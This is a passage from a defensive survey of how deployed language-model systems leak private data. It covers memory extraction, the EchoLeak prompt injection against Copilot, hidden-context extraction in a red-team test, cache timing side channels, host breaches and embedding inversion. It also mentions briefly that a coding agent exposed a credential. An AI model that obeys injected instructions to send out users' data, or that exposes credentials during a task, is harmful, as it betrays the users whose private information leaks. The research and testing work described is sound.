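*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced the MEXTRA attack. The researchers tested it on two GPT-4o agents, one that answers questions about health records and one that shops online. Each had 200 earlier user requests in memory. A language model wrote 30 attacking prompts for each agent, knowing only what kind of work the agent did. The prompts recovered 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

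Overlap among the fetched records limited these results as well. The health agent fetched four records per prompt, so 30 prompts could have exposed 120 requests, but it fetched only 55 different ones. It disclosed nearly all of these, so the main obstacle was reaching new records.

The number of requests the attacker recovered depended heavily on how the agent searched its memory. The health agent compared requests by spelling, and the attacker recovered 50. When the researchers had it compare them by meaning instead, the attacker recovered between 20 and 27, depending on the embedding model. A larger memory usually leaked more requests but a smaller share of them. The health agent leaked 31 requests with 50 records in memory and 59 with 500. After 50 prompts, there were still more requests to extract.

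MEXTRA works only if all users share one memory, as they did in these tests. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolated but Exposed* that production systems such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic tie each memory to one user, so another user's questions can't retrieve it.

The agent may still pass a user's memories to outside tools. When it books a medical appointment, for example, it may send health conditions from memory to the company that runs the booking tool. Gao and colleagues designed an attack, SPORE, in which a malicious tool operator uses the tool's replies to influence what the agent fetches and sends next. In simulations with agents running GPT-5 mini, it extracted 80% of a user's stored records when there was no limit on how often the user triggered the tool, and 47% after 20 uses. Separating memories by user protects users from one another, but the developer still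 has to restrict what the agent may send to each tool.

Checking only the final answer would miss this kind of leak because the data leaves in a tool request. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) proposes measuring leakage across every route by which an agent's data can leave. *DP-MemView* (2026) sets a mathematical limit on how much protected attributes in memory can influence all the agent's outputs over time.

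### An assistant that protected only its system prompt

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a November 2026 security test in which a real customer-support assistant protected some parts of its context better than others. The security firm Quarkslab attacked the assistant for a client before its release. The team made more than 200 attempts, and the assistant never disclosed its system prompt. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself in some way, and none succeeded.

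The team then tried a different kind of request, and on attempt 131 the assistant disclosed some of its hidden context. By the end of the test it had disclosed internal procedures written for support staff, its tool calls with the data in them, and the output of its safety classifier. To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the weakness on a mock system, so the article gives no success rates for the real one.

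A tester who had tried only to extract the system prompt would have concluded that this assistant did not leak confidential information. The rule in its prompt led it to refuse questions about itself, but did not stop it from returning documents and tool results from the same context when the request was about something else. El Yadini concludes that only filtering the output fixes the problem. A filter can recognize raw tool data fairly easily because the data has a fixed structure, but it would have much more trouble recognizing an internal procedure that the assistant had paraphrased.

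## Reaching another user's conversation

The assistant that Quarkslab tested leaked internal procedures and tool data because they were in the same context as the tester's message. That context normally doesn't include another customer's conversation, so if a customer of the bicycle retailer asks what the previous customer typed, the model can't repeat it, no matter how the question is worded.

Let q be the attacker's message, c the rest of the attacker's context, W the model's weights, and v the text that another customer typed. The model computes its answer from q, c and W alone, so

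P(answer | q, c, W, v) = P(answer | q, c, W)

This holds for every q, so adversarial optimization, which only chooses q, can't help. Each answer would be exactly as likely if the other customer had typed something else. The model may still produce a convincing but invented "previous message".

The weights W don't change between requests either. They change only when someone trains the model, so v can get into W if the company later trains on its customers' conversations. v can also get into c if the users of an agent share one memory. Otherwise, an attacker needs another connection between the two users.

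One such connection can arise inside the model's calculations. Servers process many users' requests in batches, normally without letting one affect another. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found an exception in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Under one routing rule, each expert chooses its tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's and change the output. The researchers used this to recover another user's entire prompt. But they worked with a two-layer model and could place their own messages in the victim's batch, which a customer of a commercial service can't normally do.

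### The ChatGPT incident of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch user information from a cache.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the store, and each connection returned replies in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection then received it, even if that request came from a different user. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the right type for the new request, the software treated it as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests,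 which made mix-ups more likely.

Users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The fault may have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes strangers saw very few people's details, because they would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during that window.

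The people who saw these titles hadn't typed anything special, and no filter on the model's answers would have caught the leak. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it.

### What a faster reply can reveal

A model must process the whole context before it writes the first word of an answer. The intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same text, the server can save the results for that text from the first request and reuse them for the second. This is called *prompt caching*, and it lets the second reply start sooner.

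When customers share a cache, response time becomes a *side channel*, a way for information to leak through timing or traffic rather than through the answer itself. A fast reply shows that someone recently sent a message with the same opening.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) measured this difference on llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models. Qwen3.5 9B began to reply after 47 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache, compared with 1,150 milliseconds when it was not. On each of four models, a simple time cutoff perfectly separated 50 cached requests from 50 uncached ones, even over a real internet connection. In simulations, the separation stayed perfect when network delays varied by 100 milliseconds but weakened when they varied by 500.

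An attacker learns only whether a guess was right, and the guess has to match from the first token. The retailer's assistant puts the question last, so the victim's note about a complaint in March makes the two contexts differ before the question begins. Companies that send standard forms straight to a model's API are more exposed, because an attacker who knows the form has to guess only the part that varies. Testing a guess can also put it in the cache, so the attacker can't simply repeat a doubtful measurement.

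Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reconstructed whole prompts from such clues in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper for the NDSS security conference. The open-source serving system they studied handled a request sooner when more of its text was already in the cache. The order of the replies therefore revealed the same information as their speed, and the researchers used it to recover other users' prompts piece by piece. They tested the attack under laboratory conditions. On a busy commercial service, the victim's text might leave the cache before the attacker had finished.

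In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial services shared caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers for statistical differences in response time between repeated and new messages. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all customers. The researchers informed the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between customers or documenting their caching.

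Those results are two years old, so a developer should ask the provider how it separates caches today. A separate cache for each organization protects the retailer from other companies, but it doesn't protect the retailer's customers from each other, because their requests all arrive through the retailer's account. To protect them, the retailer would need a separate cache for each user or would have to rely on the differences between their contexts.

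### Saved conversations and leftover text

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one user open another's conversation. An optional feature saves a conversation's state so that a client can resume it later. The researchers set up two clients with separate, valid keys. One saved a conversation containing a secret code, and the other asked the server to restore it. The server did so in all 200 trials, because it checked that the second client's key was valid but not that the conversation belonged to that client.

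The victim's text was now part of the attacker's context, so the attacker could try to extract it like any other hidden context. The researchers simply asked each model to continue the conversation:

| Model | Trials in which it repeated the secret |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus | 1 of 50 |

Phi-4's low score offers an operator little reassurance, because the server had already handed over the conversation and a different request might have recovered more. This is also the only case in the study where an optimized query could make a difference, though it would have had nothing to extract if the server had checked who owned the conversation.

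The researchers reported the flaw to the maintainers. It affects only shared servers where the operator has turned the feature on. On 4 July 2026, the researchers counted 1,221 publicly reachable llama.cpp servers, but that figure doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

Prompts can also remain on a server after the model has answered. After 12 users had taken turns using the same server process, Ibrahim and colleagues found 110 copies of text from 11 of them in its memory. A patch that wiped some of the places where prompts collect reduced this to 78 copies, but text from 11 users was still there. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default in the version they tested, and some were still there days later. After the researchers turned off logging, they found no more prompts in the files they searched.

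A customer typing into a chat window can't read a server's memory or log files. Someone who breaks into the server might be able to, and would then see old conversations left there as well as current ones.

### EchoLeak: instructions in the victim's inbox

An attacker who can't get the victim's text into their own context may still be able to get a message into the victim's context. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files.

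An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search step fetched that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and collect private text from the same context. It could then put the text into a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically, sending the text to the attacker.

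The attack combined prompt injection with extraction, and the wording of the message mattered a lot. The attacker's text and the victim's data were in the same context, so the argument that separate conversations are protected from each other didn't apply. The attacker could potentially obtain anything Copilot had fetched for that employee, including messages colleagues had written.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said no customers had been affected. The fix blocked this attack, but any assistant that reads outsiders' messages, has access to private files and can send data out has the same kind of risk. At the bicycle retailer, a dishonest supplier could put instructions in an invoice that an employee's assistant later reads. Training the retailer's staff not to click on suspicious links would not have stopped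 EchoLeak.

### Two million planted secrets

Many applications send their requests through other companies. An aggregator such as OpenRouter passes each request, sometimes through a reseller, to a *host*, a company that runs the model on its own servers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), every company along the route can see the entire prompt and answer.

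HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led an experiment to find out who was reading prompts sent to widely used AI services. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) describes planting *canaries*, unique strings whose later appearance proves a leak, in about two million prompts, which the team sent between July and November 2026. The canaries included web links and working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each secret existed in only one place, so any attempt to use it showed which prompt someone had read and by which route it had travelled.

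Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew about it until Dragos told them. The largest theft was of about 200 AWS keys the team had sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. The attackers took every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the planted keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The same hosts were processing real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

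Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, *Zero Data Retention*, a setting that tells a company not to store prompts after processing them, could not have protected them. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had that setting turned on.

Other people read the prompts without breaking in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers had turned on logging and collected what customers sent. One person in France, using a home internet connection, took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a server. Dragos also found a company that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The company said it had since stopped. Of about 2,000 routes Dragos traced, several hundred included a system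 it couldn't identify.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked as not for collection or retention. Fetching a link is weaker evidence of misuse than trying to log in with a stolen key, since security software may open links to check them, and Dragos recorded large US providers fetching links too. One case is harder to explain as a security check. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people opened it on six devices within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, though a stored copy of the link would have been enough.

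The Chinese developer MiniMax published its own explanation on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked Zero Data Retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached anyone else.

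OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three unnamed providers. OpenRouter also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

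The experiment doesn't show how often hosts leak real customers' prompts. It could detect a breach only if someone used a planted secret or a system opened a link. Someone who copied the prompts and did nothing with them would have left no trace, so there may have been more than three breaches.

### Other leaks at hosts

Several hosts disclosed their own incidents in November 2026. Together AI told customers in *Security event* that some prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private collection of customers' prompts that the company had kept for software testing. An intruder downloaded the prompts, which contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

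*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at another host, Fireworks AI, exposed some conversations with Notion's writing assistant. Many of the affected Notion users may never have heard of Fireworks.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and gained control of one of the company's servers. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode, which customers choose to keep their data private. NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder had accessed stored conversations from its discontinued chat product, but confirmed that the intruder took chat histories from 18 older agents.

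### Who can close each route

Better refusal training would have prevented almost none of these leaks. Most of the work falls to the companies that build applications, run servers or forward requests:

| Route | Who can close it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software returns another user's data | Application builder | Check who owns the data before showing it |
| A shared cache gives faster replies | Host | Keep a separate cache for each customer or user |
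| A client restores someone else's saved conversation | Host and software maintainers | Add an ownership check, or turn the feature off |
| A document contains instructions for the assistant | Application builder | Stop the assistant from sending data to outside addresses |
| Requests affect one another within a batch | Model developer | Use a design that processes each request independently |
| Intruders copy requests at a host | Host | Secure the servers and keep fewer prompts |
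| A reseller logs or forwards prompts | Reseller | Stop the logging and disclose every company on the route |

A model developer can also make attacks like EchoLeak less likely to work by training the model to ignore instructions in documents.

The bicycle retailer can choose how many companies handle its customers' messages, though it can't repair a host's servers. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. If the retailer adds an aggregator and a reseller instead of sending requests directly to one host, the chance of a breach somewhere on the route rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Dragos recommends that customers choose their hosts themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces, and check that their privacy settings change where requests go.

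## Embeddings and fine-tuning data compared with prompts

The bicycle retailer might also rent its search index from another company. It could send that company only the embeddings and keep the documents to itself, so it may assume that a thief who copied the index would get only numbers. The thief would not need to query the assistant, so neither a rule against disclosure nor a filter on the assistant's answers would help.

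Old customer emails can also leak from a model that the retailer has fine-tuned on them, even after the retailer deletes the emails.

### How vec2text turns numbers back into text

Let φ be the embedding model, so that φ(x) is the embedding of a text x. Nobody can simply run φ backwards. But anyone who can use the same embedding model can test a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen embedding, e. The attacker therefore looks for the closest match:

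best guess = the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

There are far too many possible texts to try them all. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) narrows the search with vec2text, a method that uses two trained models. The first takes the stolen embedding and generates a rough guess at the text, which the attacker then embeds. The second takes the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and generates a corrected guess. The attacker embeds the corrected guess and repeats the second step.

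Suppose the courier memo contains the line "We will drop the courier in June. Please do not tell the drivers." A first guess might be "We plan to change couriers in July and have not told the drivers." Its embedding would be close to the stolen one, and the second model could use the remaining difference as some evidence of what is still wrong.

The attacker can also tell when the guess is right. Two different texts very rarely have the same embedding, so if the similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly right. People who extract system prompts can't check their guesses this way.

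In their best result, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an open model. The first guess was almost never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact recovery to 41%, and tracking several candidate texts at once raised it to 92%. Optimization accounts for nearly all of this result, but for most system prompts it adds little to a plain request.

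With OpenAI's ada-002 embedding model, the researchers exactly recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. A low rate of exact recovery can still mean a serious leak. In a test on short extracts from clinical notes, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones, they recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names.

The GTR-base attack required about five million training passages paired with their embeddings. An attacker can use public text for the passages. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million documents with OpenAI's model cost $35 in 2023.

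### Later tests of vec2text

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these experiments with the inversion models the original team had released. They recovered 94% of the Wikipedia passages from GTR-base. With ada-002 they matched the original 8% on longer passages, but on 32-token passages they recovered only 5%, compared with 61% in 2023. The original team had trained a separate model for short passages but hadn't released it. An attacker whose training texts differ in length from the hidden ones may therefore do far worse than the headline figure suggests.

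They also tried to recover real leaked passwords from their embeddings. Passwords have little meaning for an embedding to represent, but the attack on ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on two newer commercial embedding models and on GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of the line in the courier memo. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

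| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests that people typed to a chatbot, not patient records. Many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often their models would have guessed right without the embedding, and they trained each model only once. But they allowed at most five rounds of correction and followed one candidate at a time, so an attacker who used more rounds or candidates might recover more. Training the attack on OpenAI's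 model took about two and a half days on five GPUs.

### Attacks that need fewer matched examples

Vec2text needs many texts paired with embeddings from the target's own embedding model, and it works best when those texts resemble the hidden ones. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared the requirements of several published attacks and found that all of them needed either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

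Keeping the name of the embedding model secret is weak protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that when a search system uses public documents, an attacker can use the documents it returns to work out which of several known models it runs.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, recovered information about texts from their embeddings without matched pairs or access to the target's model. Their method, vec2vec, relies on the idea that different embedding models arrange texts in much the same pattern but with different numbers, as two maps of a city can give the same streets different coordinates. Vec2vec learns to align the two patterns and translates the stolen embeddings into those of a model the attacker can use. The attacker then applies an ordinary inversion tool.

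This method recovers much less of the text. Jha and colleagues tried it on 50 Enron emails, and with the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. In one case, an email about an expense report that was ready for approval came back as a remark about an upcoming expense statement. A competitor with a reconstruction like that might learn that the retailer was discussing its courier, but not what it had decided.

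Vec2vec also needs a large index to learn from. In one test, after training on 50,000 of the target's embeddings, 81% of translated embeddings were closer to their correct match than to any of about 8,000 others. After training on 10,000, only 1% were. A store of 10,000 documents might therefore be too small, unless the retailer splits each document into several passages and embeds each one.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids matched pairs, but its attack has to query the target's embedding model. A language model builds up the text one token at a time, and the software keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. As it runs, the attack learns to predict the target model's embeddings from a local model's, which reduces the number of queries. The attack still sent an average of 2,180 texts to the embedding model for each text it reconstructed.

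Those queries used about 13,900 tokens per hidden text, which at the 2023 price would cost about $14 for 10,000 texts. If the retailer uses a commercial embedding model, the retailer would not see the queries, because the attacker can send them from another account.

Zero2Text's reconstructions were partial. On web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, it scored 26 out of 100 for matching words in the right order. The best rival scored 15, and vec2text scored 9 after training on only 1,000 examples from a different collection. One original text described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. Zero2Text recovered the name and purpose but added a claim missing from the original, that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry.

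### Adding noise, and removing it again

Morris and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a little random noise to every number in an embedding. Search only needs to find roughly the closest documents, while exact inversion depends on small differences. At the most useful noise level, search quality fell by 2% and the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value.

Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern. They also tried rounding each number to one of 256 levels, which saves storage space. This cut the reconstruction scores on five collections by a quarter to two-thirds, with almost no effect on search.

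But neither team tested an attack designed for the defence. Wang, Cui and colleagues did so in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026). They first worked out why ordinary vec2text fails. The stolen embedding and the embedding of every guess both contain noise. If each noise has typical length s, the difference between the two noises has typical length √2 × s. For an embedding of 768 numbers at the usual noise level, s is about 0.28, so each comparison contains noise of about 0.39. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, and eventually the second model is mostly correcting for noise.

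Wang and colleagues trained another network to remove the noise before inversion. They knew the statistical form of the noise, so they could estimate the network's errors during training from noisy embeddings alone. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for overlap in phrasing between the original and reconstructed texts.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
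| Vec2text trained without noise, used on noisy embeddings | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2text trained and used on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Noise removal, then inversion | 48.8 | 31.5 |

Removing the noise brought the score back to 78% of the noise-free value on GTR-base and 72% on GTE-base. When the researchers doubled the noise without retraining the attack, it still scored 40 on GTR-base. They gave the attacker favourable conditions, including up to seven million training texts, unrestricted use of the system that adds the noise, and knowledge of the noise level. Knowing the noise level in advance is only a small advantage, since an attacker can estimate it by embedding the same text several times.

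Stronger noise would protect the text better, but Morris and colleagues found that noise above their chosen level badly damaged search. Rounding may also fail against inversion models trained on rounded embeddings, because Seputis and colleagues used models that had not been trained on them.

Some kinds of noise come with a mathematical guarantee. Kim and colleagues tested two based on differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about the input. For any two texts A and B, the guarantee is

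P(noisy embedding | A) ≤ e^(ε × distance between A and B) × P(noisy embedding | B)

where the distance is between the two original embeddings. If ε is small, the noisy embedding is almost as likely to have come from one text as from the other. The strongest setting in the test was 0.25 for each of the embedding's 1,536 numbers, which makes ε equal to 384. For two texts at a distance of 1, the noisy embedding could then be e^384 times as likely under one as under the other. That is about 10^167, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

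The noise did help in practice. At the strongest setting, it cut Zero2Text's score on medical abstracts from 26 to 14, but Kim and colleagues didn't check how well search would work with the noise added.

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to choose the direction of the noise. Its theorem fixes how far each embedding moves but does not limit what an attacker can recover from the new position. The method cut vec2text's score to below 3 out of 100 on four collections, but text-classification accuracy fell from 86–98.5% to 74.5–79%.

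*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another type of defence, in which the owner multiplies the embeddings by a secret factor and must then protect that factor too. For now, the retailer should follow Morris and colleagues' 2023 advice and guard embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves.

### Why a model memorizes some records

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each record r in the dataset more probable, which means reducing −ln P(r). PLeak reduces the same kind of quantity by changing the query while the weights stay fixed.

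Much of a customer's email is easy to predict. Thousands of emails contain "Thank you for your help", and a model can learn the phrase without storing any one of them. But the rest of the data doesn't help predict a customer's order number, so the model can only make it more probable by storing it. Researchers call this *memorization*. To test for it, they usually give the model the beginning of a record, often 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the original text.

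Models are more likely to memorize repeated records because each copy moves the weights in the same direction. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorization increases more than proportionally with the number of copies, and models seldom memorize records with few copies. Larger models memorize more text and do so faster. A unique record is therefore less likely to leak than a repeated one, but more likely to identify someone if it does.

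Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages a model had memorized with others it had learned in a similar way but not memorized. Short strings from the memorized passages appeared far more often elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. At the retailer, each reply in an email thread may quote all the earlier messages. A customer who gave an address once and then wrote back five times could leave six copies of it, even though no two emails are identical.

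In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents that the models could not have seen before. At first, the models could complete almost none of the text. They soon memorized the training documents word for word, but still couldn't complete similar documents left out of training. Models learn plausible prose like this faster than random strings, so a developer who plants only random strings as canaries may underestimate how well a model remembers ordinary emails.

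The number of copies also affects the result of a canary test. To account for this, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) plants canaries at six levels of repetition and tries to extract every one. It reports the lowest level at which any canary is extracted and the lowest at which at least half are. A single average would depend on how often the tester chose to repeat each canary.

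### What attackers have recovered from trained models

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that suitable prompts could make a language model reproduce parts of its training data, and Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. Both studies looked at the large datasets used for a model's original training. A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller, and training often goes through it several times.

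*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested four versions of an extraction attack on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. The attacks recovered almost nothing before the model was fine-tuned on Enron emails. After five passes through the emails, 18% to 35% of the attacks' output was correct.

Attackers may also be able to contribute to the dataset. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker who had supplied 100 training examples later extracted other people's examples almost word for word, at rates of about 6% to 7.5% on two models. Increasing the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000 examples hardly changed these rates. On a larger model, the rate was 8.8% with 50 contributed examples and 8.4% with 100. The retailer would train on emails written by its customers, so any customer could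 be a contributor.

The longest recovered passages come from original training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models by giving them text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and trying to extract the rest. The longest nearly exact passage from each model was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. These models are no longer current, but the results show that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant doesn't erase what it has memorized.

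Results for a famous novel are a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a customer's email, because the training data probably contained many copies and quotations of the novel. Even *A Game of Thrones*, another well-known book, was harder to extract. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of it nearly exactly, or 1.3% of the book.

Developers can reduce memorization by changing how they train models. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a method that leaves some tokens out of the training objective, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a long passage. The developers added passages from old books to the training data up to 128 times, and the model reproduced them no better than passages that were not in the data. This experimental result concerns long passages and does not guarantee that the method prevents memorization. A short order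 number might contain none of the omitted tokens, so the model could still memorize it.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

PLeak recovered 68% of the system prompts in its test on real applications, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, and the attack on crowdsourced data recovered about 6% to 9% of training examples. These figures don't mean that prompts are the riskiest place to store a secret and training data is the safest.

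The results for GTR-base show how much the recovery rate depends on the test. Vec2text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings in 2023, 94% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. The embedding model was no safer in 2026, but Elaasar and Lopes used different training texts, fewer rounds of correction and only one candidate at a time.

The studies also measure different things. PLeak's 68% is the share of prompts recovered in full, all of which their developers had published. The 80% for vec2vec is the share of emails about which the attacker learned anything. The 18% to 35% for LLaDA-8B is the share of the attacker's output that was correct, so it doesn't show how many of the emails could be recovered.

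Even for one model and one set of emails, the extraction rate depends on how testers count extracted text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested this on Enron emails with Pythia, a family of open models. Testers who always pick the most likely next token miss text that the model would sometimes produce when choosing tokens at random, and they miss more of it with larger models. Testers also find more text if they accept a few wrong tokens. The same methods found no matches among emails outside the training data, so the additional matches were not coincidences.

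The harm from an attack depends on how many secrets are at risk as well as the share it recovers. An attack that recovers 8% of a retailer's 10,000 customer emails exposes 800 messages, which could be far worse for the retailer than the certain loss of one system prompt.

### The four places compared

| | System prompt | Retrieved documents | Embeddings | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker must hold** | A customer account | An account whose searches can reach the documents | A copy of the embeddings, and usually access to the embedding model or some matched examples | Access to the fine-tuned model, and often the beginning of a record |
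| **Role of optimization** | Small for most targets, larger when the model has instructions to refuse | Finding questions that fetch new documents | Central, because the attack is a search for the text that matches | Small, because repetition in the data matters more |
| **How exact the recovery is** | Often close to word for word, but hard for the attacker to confirm | Word for word or a paraphrase, depending on the model and the question | Exact for some short texts, otherwise often names and general meaning | Word for word for some repeated text, seldom for text that appeared once |
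| **Whether the company can withdraw the secret** | Yes, from the next request | Yes, by removing the document from the index | Yes from its own index, but not from a stolen copy | Only by retraining or by approximate removal |
| **Which protection has a proof** | Leaving the secret out | Checking permissions before the search, if the check works correctly | Noise with differential privacy, though the guarantee was almost empty at the levels tested | Differential privacy in training, which limits the influence of each record |

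Deleting a leaked secret doesn't take it back from people who have already read it. A retailer can replace a leaked password but not a customer's medical history, so personal data is the worst thing to put in a fine-tuning dataset, which is also the hardest place to remove it from.

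## Testing a deployment and reading the results

The bicycle retailer has to attack its own assistant to measure its risk, because published extraction rates depend heavily on the model, the secret and the test conditions. It has a large advantage over an outside attacker because it can change the hidden text to make leaks easier to detect.

### Setting up the test

The retailer should first write down a claim that a test could disprove, such as "A customer with one account, sending 50 messages a day for a week, cannot find out the £40 limit." This specifies the secret, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, whereas "The assistant is secure" is too vague to test. The tester should then use the same chat window as customers, because the filters, the search step and the tools all affect what information leaks, and a test of the model alone would miss their effects.

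Next, the retailer makes a test copy of the assistant and plants canaries in it, much as HD Moore's team did in prompts. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the memory and the documents should each contain a different one. Software can search thousands of answers for the canaries, and if one turns up, the tester knows which part leaked. A random string of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10^28 possible values, so a model won't produce the right one by accident.

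Random strings miss some leaks. A model that paraphrases its instructions may leave the string out, and nobody can infer the string from ordinary answers because it doesn't affect what the assistant does. The retailer should also plant invented facts, such as a memo about dropping a courier called Larkmoor Parcels, since a paraphrase would probably keep the name. To test for inference, it can set a different compensation limit in each of several copies and have a tester who doesn't know the limits estimate them. If the estimates follow the real limits, the assistant is leaking the limit even if no answer states it.

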